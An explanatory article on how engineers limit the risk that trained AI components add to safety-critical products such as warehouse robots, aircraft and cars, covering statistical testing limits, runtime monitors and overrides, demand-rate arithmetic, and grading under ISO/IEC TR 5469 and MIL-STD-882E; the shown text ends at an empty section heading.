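# Limiting how much an AI component adds to the risk of a safety-critical product

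## Why engineers try to use AI without having to trust it

Safety-critical products are those whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. They include cars, aircraft, industrial machines, chemical plants and many medical devices. More and more of them contain an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model rather than from explicitly programmed rules or plain mechanics. Engineers want these components because they do some jobs, above all recognising objects in camera images, better than any program people know how to write by hand. But often nobody can show that the component is reliable enough for lives to depend on it. One solution is to design the product so that the component's errors matter little, by confining what it can affect and letting conventional logic or a person overrule it.

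### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

A wheeled warehouse robot may carry loaded shelves between storage and packing stations, in aisles where people also walk. Its neural network (a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on examples) turns camera and laser-scanner readings into steering and speed commands many times a second. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) simulates a small version, which weighs 5 kg and drives around a 25-by-20-metre warehouse of shelving, pallets and crates. Its learned planners were trained on 10,000 example trips, all produced by conventional navigation software. A commercial robot carrying a full shelf weighs far more than the simulated one and can hurt someone.

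ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) provides the standard vocabulary for that possibility. This technical report takes most of its safety terms from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Harm is physical injury, or damage to people's health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy robot moving near a person. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a robot that scuffs boxes every day may pose less risk than one that crushes a foot once in ten years. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product can still carry some risk.

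A safety function is meant to bring the product to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazard arises. For the robot, the obvious safe state is standing still with the brakes on, and the obvious safety function is a circuit that cuts the drive power when the scanner detects something within stopping distance. Each time that circuit has to act is called a demand. Some products don't have such a convenient safe state, such as an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

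Safety functions can fail too, and engineers treat random and systematic failures differently. Random failures come from wear, breakage or electrical disturbance. Manufacturers can measure how often a type of brake fails, and a designer can fit a second brake in case the first fails. Systematic failures come from a flaw in the design, manufacturing or procedures, and engineers can eliminate them only by correcting that flaw. Software failures are systematic. Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that programs do not wear out, and that their faults are present from the start and show up when an input triggers them. Adding a second copy of the same program or neural network doesn't help, because it contains the same faults.

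IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, to express how far people must be able to rely on a safety function. Each step up allows roughly a tenth as many dangerous failures and requires stricter development practices.

### Why a trained model resists the usual evidence

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines the steps of conventional safety engineering. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it, search for circumstances that could lead to harm, and write safety requirements that remove or reduce each hazard. They then specify how the system will work and verify the finished system against the requirements. Finally, they write an assurance case, a structured argument that these steps justify confidence in the system. Machine learning makes specification and verification hard because engineers lack strong knowledge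 of how a trained model operates in any given instance.

Suppose the robot followed a hand-written rule to slow to walking pace whenever an obstacle is nearer than two metres. A reviewer can read that rule, trace it back to the hazard it addresses, and test it at 1.9 and 2.1 metres. A trained network contains no such rule, and its training examples take the place of the written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that nobody can collect every possible camera image in combination with every possible laser scan, so a specification made of data is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the hope that the network behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its examples.

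Fixing faults one at a time does not work well either. In ordinary safety software, each identified risk has its own countermeasure, which engineers can test separately. ISO/IEC notes that a trained model cannot be separated into countermeasures in this way. If the robot's makers add a thousand pictures of forklifts to correct a weakness with forklifts, the new data may also change how the robot behaves around people, and they cannot find out whether it has by inspecting the network. A network may also have learned the wrong thing. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

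Unfamiliar inputs cause the most visible drops in performance. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested seven learned robot controllers under clean conditions and then with disturbances such as delayed actions and distracting objects. Their success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged about 58% success after a change of camera viewpoint and 60% after a change to the robot itself, while lighting changes did much less harm. The best of the six still averaged 85% across all the disturbances, so the weakness varies considerably between models. These figures count unfinished tasks, which need not injure anyone, but they show that a score under familiar conditions is a poor guide to performance under unfamiliar ones.

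Collisions follow a similar pattern. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) reports trials of a walking robot among real obstacles. The robot hit nothing when the obstacles were solid, convex shapes like those in its training. It collided with ladders that had cardboard tubes sticking out of them, and with tubes hanging at head height. The experimenters chose the hanging tubes to be difficult. A thin tube returns very little laser light, so any navigation software might have struggled with them, but warehouses also contain thin hanging objects.

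It would help if the network gave some sign that it was likely to fail. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether the internal scores of navigation models predict collisions, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.301 to 0.673. In places where the robot had not previously got stuck, a plain depth measurement from a sensor outside the model predicted collisions better, reaching 0.714 to 0.851 against 0.478 to 0.645 for the models' own signals.

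The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rely on statistical assumptions that give little weight to rare events. The same report describes a warehouse as reasonably predictable compared with a public road, so the warehouse robot is one of the easier cases.

### Why more testing does not settle the matter

If nobody can inspect the network, perhaps one can simply run it for long enough. How long is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the robot makes dangerous errors at a constant average rate of λ per hour, each independent of the last. The probability of getting through *t* hours without one is then

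P(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−λ*t*).

The makers want to show that λ is below some target *p*. If the true rate were *p* or worse, a clean run of *t* hours would have a probability of at most e^(−*pt*). They can claim 95% confidence once that probability is down to 5%:

e^(−*pt*) = 0.05, so *t* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

The rule of three requires about 3/*p* hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* per hour. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p* hours. For a safety function that acts only occasionally, the same calculation uses demands instead of hours.

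| Target rate of dangerous errors, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, day and night | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row comes from civil aviation, where the best-known requirement allows fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. The official requirement did not count software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the number reasonable. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and the system is likely to be one of many on board.

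Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, did the calculation another way. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a stricter target than the one in the table, and worked out how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. The expected wait is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They say that budgets for this kind of system rarely allow more than ten copies.

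Statisticians who start from an observer's beliefs do no better. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone with no prior opinion about a program, having watched it run for *t* hours without failure, should give only even odds that it will run for another *t*. To believe after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has a median life of a million hours, an observer must have more or less believed it before the testing began.

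All of this assumes that the test resembles real use and that the software stays the same. AI components make both assumptions harder to meet. The National Academies want products that operate in open surroundings to be retrained as new kinds of object appear, but on a strict reading a retrained network is a new product, so its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought their basic conclusion still held. With simulation, the doubt shifts to the test set-up and the method for deciding which runs pass. A billion simulated hours in a warehouse without hanging tubes provide no evidence about how the system handles hanging tubes. The standards do not resolve the difficulty. According to *Software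 Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

Testing is still useful. Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what it can support. The limit depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation it is practical to observe. A fleet of 1,000 robots could support a claim of 10⁻⁵ in a fortnight, provided that someone notices every dangerous error. How reliable the product needs its AI component to be therefore matters a great deal, and the designer can change that.

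### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Engineers made such changes long before neural networks. A nuclear plant has a trip system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the reactor down. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the protection envelope around a reactor as a set of limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and flow. Checking these limits doesn't require a detailed picture of the core. Railway signals go to "stop" when the signalling system detects certain faults.

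In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) apply this tradition to machine learning. They distinguish safe AI, which means showing that the AI itself is safe, from safe use of AI, which means showing that the product is safe with the AI in it. Safe use may be possible even when the AI itself can't be proven safe. They worry that pursuing safe AI leads engineers to choose weaker models, because the most capable ones are the hardest to prove safe.

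Their main example is a car. They argue that adaptive cruise control can use AI freely because a separate collision-avoidance function keeps the car safe, and that function needs only radar or laser ranging and simple rules. If the AI goes wrong, the safety function intervenes and the journey is disrupted. They count this as a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous proof than a safety problem. This approach suits a car less well than a warehouse robot, which can stop in an aisle until someone comes, because a sudden stop on a motorway is itself a hazard. For lane-keeping, they suggest a cable under the road surface that the car can sense, but this would have to be installed. They describe the example as simplified, and concede that in autonomous driving AI is sometimes the only realistic option.

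Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw the same distinction more sharply in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They treat AI components as untrusted black boxes that something outside must check or guard while the product runs, and they consider attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy intrinsically difficult and seldom convincing. They also point out that a guard that has to recognise what is in front of the robot may need AI of its own, which raises the same problem of trust.

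One reason to rely on conventional parts is their record. Bloomfield and Rushby report no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure to verify software against its requirements. The failures they know of came from the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design did not account for the loss of a single sensor. Even a simple, well-verified override can therefore miss a hazard that nobody wrote into the requirements, which is one reason engineers disagree about how much limiting the AI improves a product's safety.

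Engineers can limit the risk an AI component adds to a product in three broad ways. Localisation confines the component in advance, for instance by letting a neural network choose a robot's route but giving it no connection to the emergency brake. Non-AI override lets conventional logic replace, change or block the network's commands during operation, as when a scanner circuit cuts the robot's drive power. Human override gives that authority to a person, such as a floor supervisor with a stop button. The AI contribution to the product's risk is the risk of harm from the network's errors that remains after all these protections have acted.

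## What it means for an AI component to contribute to risk

The risk that remains after the protections have acted can be small even when the AI component performs nearly all of the product's functions. The warehouse robot's network issues every steering and speed command, and it provides most of the benefit because the robot could not deliver shelves without it. But if the scanner circuit almost always cuts the drive power in time, very few of the network's errors hurt anybody.

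Conversely, a small network that does little can add a lot of risk. The same robot might contain another, much smaller network that only signals to the scanner circuit when the object ahead is a packing station, so that the robot can dock without triggering its own brakes. This network would work for a few seconds on each trip and save a little time. But if it once mistook a crouching person for a packing station, it would switch off the automatic braking that should protect that person.

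### Why an error rate is not a risk

The AI's error rate is also a poor measure of its contribution to risk, because an error usually has to get past several other parts before it hurts anyone. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British professional body for engineers, describes a chain from a machine-learning failure to a software failure, a system failure and finally a hazard. A failure at one stage doesn't always lead to the next. For example, the robot's ordinary software might discard an impossible speed command, or the robot might swerve in an empty aisle.

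A good average score can also hide the errors that matter. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a simulated runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images, and a conventional controller steered to keep it within two metres. In one test, under an overcast midday sky, a network trained on clear weather never wrongly reported that the aircraft was outside the limit, but it recognised only 1% of the moments when the aircraft was. If the aircraft seldom strays, such a network is right nearly all the time but misses almost every case that could end in an accident.

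Asaadi and colleagues point out that the aircraft can break the two-metre limit even when the network measures the distance accurately, because the controller and the aircraft's inertia also affect its path.

### A formula for the product's risk

To put numbers on this, take accidents of one severity, such as serious injuries, and let R be the expected number per year. Then

R = a·q + f·s + r

where

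- *a* is the number of dangerous AI errors per year, meaning errors that would cause such an accident if nothing intervened;
- *q* is the chance that the protection fails to prevent the accident, given such an error;
- *f* is the number of unneeded interventions per year;
- *s* is the chance that an unneeded intervention itself causes such an accident;
- *r* is all the product's other risk, from worn brakes to hazards that nobody thought of.

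The AI contribution is a·q, plus any part of f·s that the network's harmless errors trigger. For example, a robot might drift towards an empty pallet, stop sharply and throw its load onto someone.

Suppose a robot makes one dangerous error a year, and its scanner circuit fails to handle one in 1,000 such errors. That gives 0.001 serious injuries a year. The circuit also stops the robot unnecessarily 50 times a year because of dust or reflections, and one in 100,000 of these stops injures somebody, which adds 0.0005. If everything else adds 0.002, the total is 0.0035. The AI contributes 0.001 of that, less than a third, although the network does all the driving.

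Localisation mainly lowers *a*. If a network cannot command a speed above walking pace, it may be wrong as often as before, but fewer of its errors could injure anyone. Localisation can also keep *q* low, since a network that shares no computer with the emergency brake cannot crash the brake's software. An override, by conventional logic or a person, lowers *q* by catching dangerous errors after they happen. Overrides also act when they don't need to, which raises *f*. Designers can lower *s* by choosing a gentler response, such as slowing down before stopping.

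### What unneeded interventions cost

Lowering *q* usually raises *f*, which can make the robot more dangerous overall even though the AI contribution falls. If the robot's makers turn up the scanner's sensitivity, they might halve *q* and quadruple the number of unneeded stops. The AI contribution would then fall from 0.001 to 0.0005 injuries a year, but injuries from the stops would rise from 0.0005 to 0.002, raising the total from 0.0035 to 0.0045.

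In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. They then added as many as three monitors. One checked that the aircraft's position and attitude fitted a normal approach, one that the image's brightness and similar properties resembled those of the training images, and one that the network's internal values resembled those of its correct detections. Each value of *q* below is the rate of errors the monitors missed divided by the original 20.2%.

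| Monitors in use | Errors that got through, % of all images | Chance of missing an error (*q*) | Correct results rejected, % of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal values | 16.2 | 0.80 | 6.6 |
| Position and internal values | 12.7 | 0.63 | 20.3 |
| All three | 10.5 | 0.52 | 31.1 |

These figures are per image, and many of the errors would not endanger an aircraft, because the scoring required the network to outline the runway very closely. Still, the monitors together missed half the errors and rejected about 39% of the images the network got right (31.1 of every 79.8). Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much for use in safety-critical systems. When they added heavy noise to the images, the monitor of image properties let no errors through, because it rejected every image.

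*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same accounting to cars and adds that the perception system would ideally work well enough within its operating domain to need no monitor. That would lower *a* without changing *f*.

Setting the threshold often requires judgement. For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the aircraft was more than two metres off the centreline, and treated a 30% chance as too high to continue with confidence. They and their industrial partners chose 30% to balance the danger of running off the runway against stopping too often.

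The right balance depends on *s*, which varies greatly between products. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) compares lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground. When lift doors reopen for nobody, passengers lose a little time, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on a person. An unneeded takeover of a fighter jet interrupts its mission, and pilots came to trust Auto GCAS only because its designers kept false alarms very rare.

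The risk from a component's error also depends on when the error occurs. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly and rolled so fast that a conventional monitor classified the readings as faulty. This triggered a reset of part of the electronics, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

Frequent false alarms can even raise *q*. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes how the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is protected, and warns that frequent unneeded interventions may hide genuine faults. A floor supervisor who has restarted a robot after forty false alarms in a week will probably check less carefully the next time it stops.

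### More demands on the same protection

An AI component can make a product more dangerous without weakening the product's protective functions. Suppose a protective function fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. With the old control software, it was needed once in a hundred years, so the expected number of accidents was 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ a year. If a network replaces that software and causes such a situation once a year, the expected number rises 100-fold to 1 × 0.001 = 10⁻³ a year, even though the protective function works exactly as well as before and would pass the same tests.

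IET warns that an AI system might increase the number of demands on the safety system in this way, and so increase the risk that the safety system responds incorrectly. It adds that each demand may leave the product in an abnormal recovery state, where harm is more likely. For example, a chemical plant that has shut down must restart from unusual temperatures and pressures.

Extra demands can mean the product needs a more reliable safety function. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, describe a process-industry case in which a valve must open when gas pressure in a drum gets too high. At two demands a year, the function must fail no more than once in 200 demands, which corresponds to SIL 2. At 20 demands a year, the limit is once in 2,000, or SIL 3. To meet the stricter limit with the same equipment, the operators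 would have to test it 36 times a year instead of about four, and that much testing would wear out the parts.

Multiplying the number of demands by the chance of failure assumes that demands are rare and that failures are independent from one demand to the next. IEC 61508 defines low-demand mode as a safety function having to act no more than once a year. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows how the multiplication gives wrong results at higher demand rates. His example is a safety function that breaks once in 25 years and is tested every year. A break goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the function is broken at any moment is about 0.02. At 100 demands a year, the multiplication gives two accidents a year. The rate cannot be that high, because each accident requires a broken safety function, and this one breaks only once in 25 years.

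For a simple function without a spare, King gives the accident rate as

H = λ(1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

where λ is how often the function breaks per year, *D* is the number of demands per year and *T* is the time between tests in years. A function that fails once in 1,000 demands under annual testing has a λ of 0.002. The two methods then compare as follows.

| Demands per year | Accidents per year, by multiplication | Accidents per year, by King's formula |
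|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

At one demand a year, the multiplication slightly overestimates the accident rate, and the actual increase is closer to 80-fold than 100-fold. With more frequent demands, the accident rate levels off at the rate at which the protection breaks.

This ceiling applies only to protection that fails by breaking, not to systematic failures. For example, a scanner that cannot detect thin hanging tubes can be in working order and pass its annual test. It still fails every time the robot heads for a hanging tube, so the more often the network steers towards one, the more collisions there are.

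The demand rate can also change after the designers have estimated it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. Many trained with run-time assurance, in which a trusted filter corrects unsafe actions. They then tested the controllers with and without the filter, and concluded that training with the filter always risks making the controller depend on it. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found something similar with a robot learning to open a drawer. When corrections continued throughout training, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. One possible explanation was that the robot relied too much on the corrections. Another was that the system mistook small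 movements for being stuck and intervened too often.

The estimate is even less durable if the model keeps learning in service. Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, point out that the frequency of demands may then drift, so any safety argument that assumes a particular frequency holds only for a limited time. They also ask whether an AI might hand over control so often that it overwhelms the safety system.

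### Upgrading a product with and without a separate safety function

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways of adding AI to an existing control system. In one, the product already has a safety function independent of its controls, as a nuclear plant does, and its old control software performs fairly well and seldom triggers that function. The designers keep both and add the AI and a monitor. In every control cycle, the monitor uses the state of the process to select either the AI or the old software to control the next cycle. For example, if the AI lets the pressure drift upwards, the old software takes over, preferably before the safety function has to act.

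Winther and Fredriksen see this monitor as a way to keep the product reliable, since the separate function handles safety. The new safety argument only has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with that function. They conclude that "safety will be as before", and that the AI could even keep learning while in use.

The product stays as safe as before only if demands on the safety function stay as rare as before, and that depends on the monitor. Suppose the AI makes ten dangerous errors a year, and the monitor and old software together handle 99% of them. The safety function then faces 0.1 demands a year. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, there will be 10⁻⁴ accidents a year on average. With the old software alone, the safety function faced 0.01 demands a year, which gave 10⁻⁵ accidents a year. The new rate may well be tolerable, but it is ten times the old one, and defending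 it requires evidence about the monitor too.

In the other design there is no separate safety function, and the old control software used to keep the product safe by itself. After the upgrade, the monitor and the old software have to do so together. Winther and Fredriksen want evidence that the monitor will notice trouble and hand over control before the product becomes unsafe, that the old software can then avoid an unsafe state, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old software fail. With the same numbers as before, this design has 0.1 accidents a year, 1,000 times as many as the one with a separate safety function. (Both sums assume that the protections fail independently of the AI and of each other, which is often untrue.)

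The old software also gets a harder job. It used to control the process all the time and could keep it well away from the limits, but now it takes over only after the AI has brought the process close to them. Winther and Fredriksen prefer a separate safety function but consider this design workable in many cases, depending on how fast the process can change. There is plenty of time to switch controllers when a large tank takes an hour to fill, but very little when a robot is one metre from a person.

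### Comparing the product with and without its AI

One way to judge an AI component's contribution to risk is the counterfactual test, which compares the product's risk with and without the AI. The tester must decide what would replace the AI, because the alternatives have different accident rates. A warehouse, for example, could use older navigation software, forklifts with human drivers, or people pushing trolleys.

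The change in total risk can differ a great deal from the AI contribution. The contribution consists of harm from the AI's errors, so it is never less than zero, but total risk can fall if the AI removes other dangers. If the robots replace tired forklift drivers, the drivers' mistakes disappear from *r*, and the warehouse may become safer even though the network occasionally injures someone. IET accepts that AI could improve safety by controlling things that nobody could control before, but doubts that anyone could trust AI enough to let it replace conventional safety systems.

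Engineers can apply the same comparison to a protection. *RESCUE* (2026) did this for monitors that raise an alarm when a learned robot controller seems about to fail. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on conventional measures of detection and timing. However, they passed none of the 15 checks of whether acting on their alarms gave better results than never intervening, and they beat random alarms raised at the same rate in only five of 15. Changing how the robot responded to the same alarm sometimes improved the results, so a monitor's value depends partly on that response.

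### Assuming that the AI always errs

The counterfactual test requires an estimate of how often the AI makes dangerous errors, which is hard to get. The worst-case test does not need this estimate because it assumes that the AI errs every time.

Engineers already do this with ordinary software when they draw fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. If an accident needs several independent failures at once, they multiply the probabilities. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) cites the US military's system safety standard, according to which the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine. Under a companion handbook, engineers should set that probability to 1 unless they have analysis to support a lower figure.

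Smith's simplest examples assume that the software will fail, so all the safety comes from the other parts. Each hardware safeguard fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a human operator with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the software alone can cause an accident, the probability of the accident is 1. If an operator also has to fail, it is 1 in 1,000. If two hardware safeguards have to fail instead of the operator, it is 1 in 100 million. Official schemes grade the role of software in roughly the same way.

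Smith's larger example, a hypothetical launcher that might fire by accident, shows why it is wise to assume a pessimistic probability of software failure. When that probability is set to 1, the probability of an accidental launch is about 10⁻⁶. When it is set to 0.1, the probability of an accidental launch drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹², more than 250,000 times lower. A tenfold reduction can have such a large effect only if the fault tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures as if they were independent. Software faults often share a cause, so most of that improvement might not exist.

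For the warehouse robot, the worst case is a network that always steers at full speed towards the nearest person. The scanner circuit then faces constant demands. If the circuit has no blind spots and can fail only by breaking, then by King's formula, the accident rate equals the circuit's failure rate, which was 0.002 a year in the earlier example. We can calculate this without knowing anything about the network. The circuit must also keep the robot stopped until someone has inspected it. A robot that restarted by itself every minute would stop half a million times a year, and even one injury per 100,000 stops would mean about five injuries a year.

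The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the warehouse tolerates at most 0.005 cases a year of a robot striking a person. With the scanner circuit in place, the AI robot passes the worst-case test, at 0.002. But suppose the old navigation software caused so few demands on the circuit that the rate was 10⁻⁵, and the AI raises it to nearly 10⁻³. The robot then fails the counterfactual test badly, because it is much less safe than the one it replaced.

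A cheaper robot might have no scanner circuit and rely on its navigation software to avoid people. If it hit someone 0.004 times a year with the old software and 0.001 times a year with the AI, the AI passes the counterfactual test because it prevents three-quarters of the accidents. It still fails the worst-case test, since nothing would stop the robot from hitting people if the network always erred.

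A warehouse owner would have good reason to choose the AI version of the cheaper robot if the figure of 0.001 is right. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the true figure is no higher would take about 3,000 robot-years without such an accident, or three years with a fleet of 1,000 robots. The count would start again whenever the makers retrained the network.

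## How standards and law grade the role of an AI component

Officials deciding whether to approve a product rarely have good figures for *a*, the number of dangerous AI errors, or *q*, the chance that the protection fails to stop one. Standards bodies and regulators therefore grade the component's role by what it controls, how bad the worst accident could be, and what else could prevent that accident. The grade determines how much evidence the makers must produce, and sometimes whether they may use the component.

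### Usage levels and technology classes

One scheme for grading an AI component's role appears in the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, whose usage levels describe what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network that decides when to brake for a person |
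| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | A network that reports a dirty scanner lens |
| B1 | A tool for developing a safety-related function that will decide automatically | A program that proposes the braking rule |
| B2 | A tool for developing a function that will not decide automatically | A program that helps design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network whose driving changes how often the scanner circuit must act |
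| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A network that counts parcels on its own computer |

ISO/IEC also sorts the technology itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology also needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows methods that would reduce the risk enough. One component can contain technology from several classes. In a neural network, the program libraries that do the arithmetic can be Class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

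The scheme combines the two gradings in a table. From level A1 to level C, existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted route. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes. A company can therefore use a Class III network under this scheme only if the network cannot affect any safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the network may keep learning after the product goes into use.

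To qualify for level D, a component needs both "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". ISO/IEC gives the example of a hypervisor, software that keeps programs on the same computer apart so that a crash in one cannot spread to another. But segregation alone would not get the warehouse robot's navigation network into level D. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The navigation network does that even if it has its own computer and wiring, because the scanner circuit has to act every time the network steers the robot toward a person.

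To reach level D, the robot's makers would have to control the network's behaviour too. They might impose conventional limits on speed and route that keep demands on the scanner circuit within the number they designed it for. They would then need evidence that those limits work, which is much easier to get than evidence about the network.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the requirements will cover both AI inside safety functions and non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI. A joint working group of AI and functional-safety specialists is developing the series, according to BSI, the British standards body. Progress is slow, and the project page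 for the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, lists a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In May 2026, shops still sold ISO/IEC TR 5469 as the current edition.

### Control categories in the US military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, applies to software of any kind in defence equipment. Engineers grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware, rather than by estimating how often it fails. They then use a table to combine that grade with the severity of the worst possible accident, where "catastrophic" includes deaths. The result is a criticality index from 1 (strictest) to 5.

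| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing else can step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but independent mechanisms have time to step in; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
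| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters to safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

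At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing. If a project skips any of the required work, its manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, serious, medium or low, depending on the index. The manager can then either pay for the missing work or ask the responsible authority to accept the risk.

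The index sets the minimum work needed to assess risk, and the Department of Defense stresses that it does not measure the risk itself. For a trained neural network, some of that work achieves little. Someone who analyses the network's code reads the program that multiplies the numbers, not the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. A team could therefore complete every task at index 1 and still know little about how the network will behave on an unfamiliar road.

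The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is Change 1 to the 2012 text. In Pentagon conference slides titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link that change to a policy on reducing harm to civilians and report that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. The Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the Pentagon chose to keep the standard instead of adopting one from outside.

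### One steering network graded three times

Suppose a deep neural network can steer a car, including to change lanes, and its worst error could kill someone. The severity is then catastrophic, and the grade of the network's role depends on the rest of the design.

If the network steers alone and nothing could catch an error in time, it belongs in control category 1, with index 1. Under the ISO/IEC scheme, it is at level A1, where there is no accepted way to use a Class III network.

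The designers could add an independent mechanism that detects when the car is leaving its lane and brings it to a controlled stop. (ASTM F3269, an aviation standard, covers arrangements of this kind.) This moves the network to category 2, but its index in the catastrophic column is still 1, so a single safeguard doesn't reduce the required work when lives are at stake. Index 2 would require category 3, with several independent safeguards for each hazard and something else completing the network's commands. The same mechanism can count for far more under the ISO/IEC scheme. The network goes from having no accepted route to needing only existing standards if the designers can show both segregation and behaviour control, but it stops at level C and gains nothing if they can show only segregation.

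In the final case, the network no longer controls the wheel. It lights an arrow when it classifies the next lane as clear, and the driver decides whether to move over. A driver who ignores the arrow stays safely in lane, so the network fits category 4 and its index improves to 3. If the display instead showed an instruction to swerve at once to avoid a collision, the network would be back in category 2 with index 1. On the ISO/IEC scale, losing control of the wheel moves the network only from A1 to A2, where a Class III network still has no accepted route.

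| Arrangement | ISO/IEC usage level | Department of Defense category | Index for a fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers alone | A1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steers, with one independent safeguard | C or D | 2 | 1 |
| Advises on lane changes | A2 | 4 | 3 |

The military scheme ranks handing the decision to a person above adding an independent safeguard, and the ISO/IEC scheme ranks them the other way round. Neither ranking is right in general, because the better option is whichever gives the lower *q*. The military ranking is right only when the driver catches more errors than the safeguard would.

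### Model influence in medicine and AI levels in aviation

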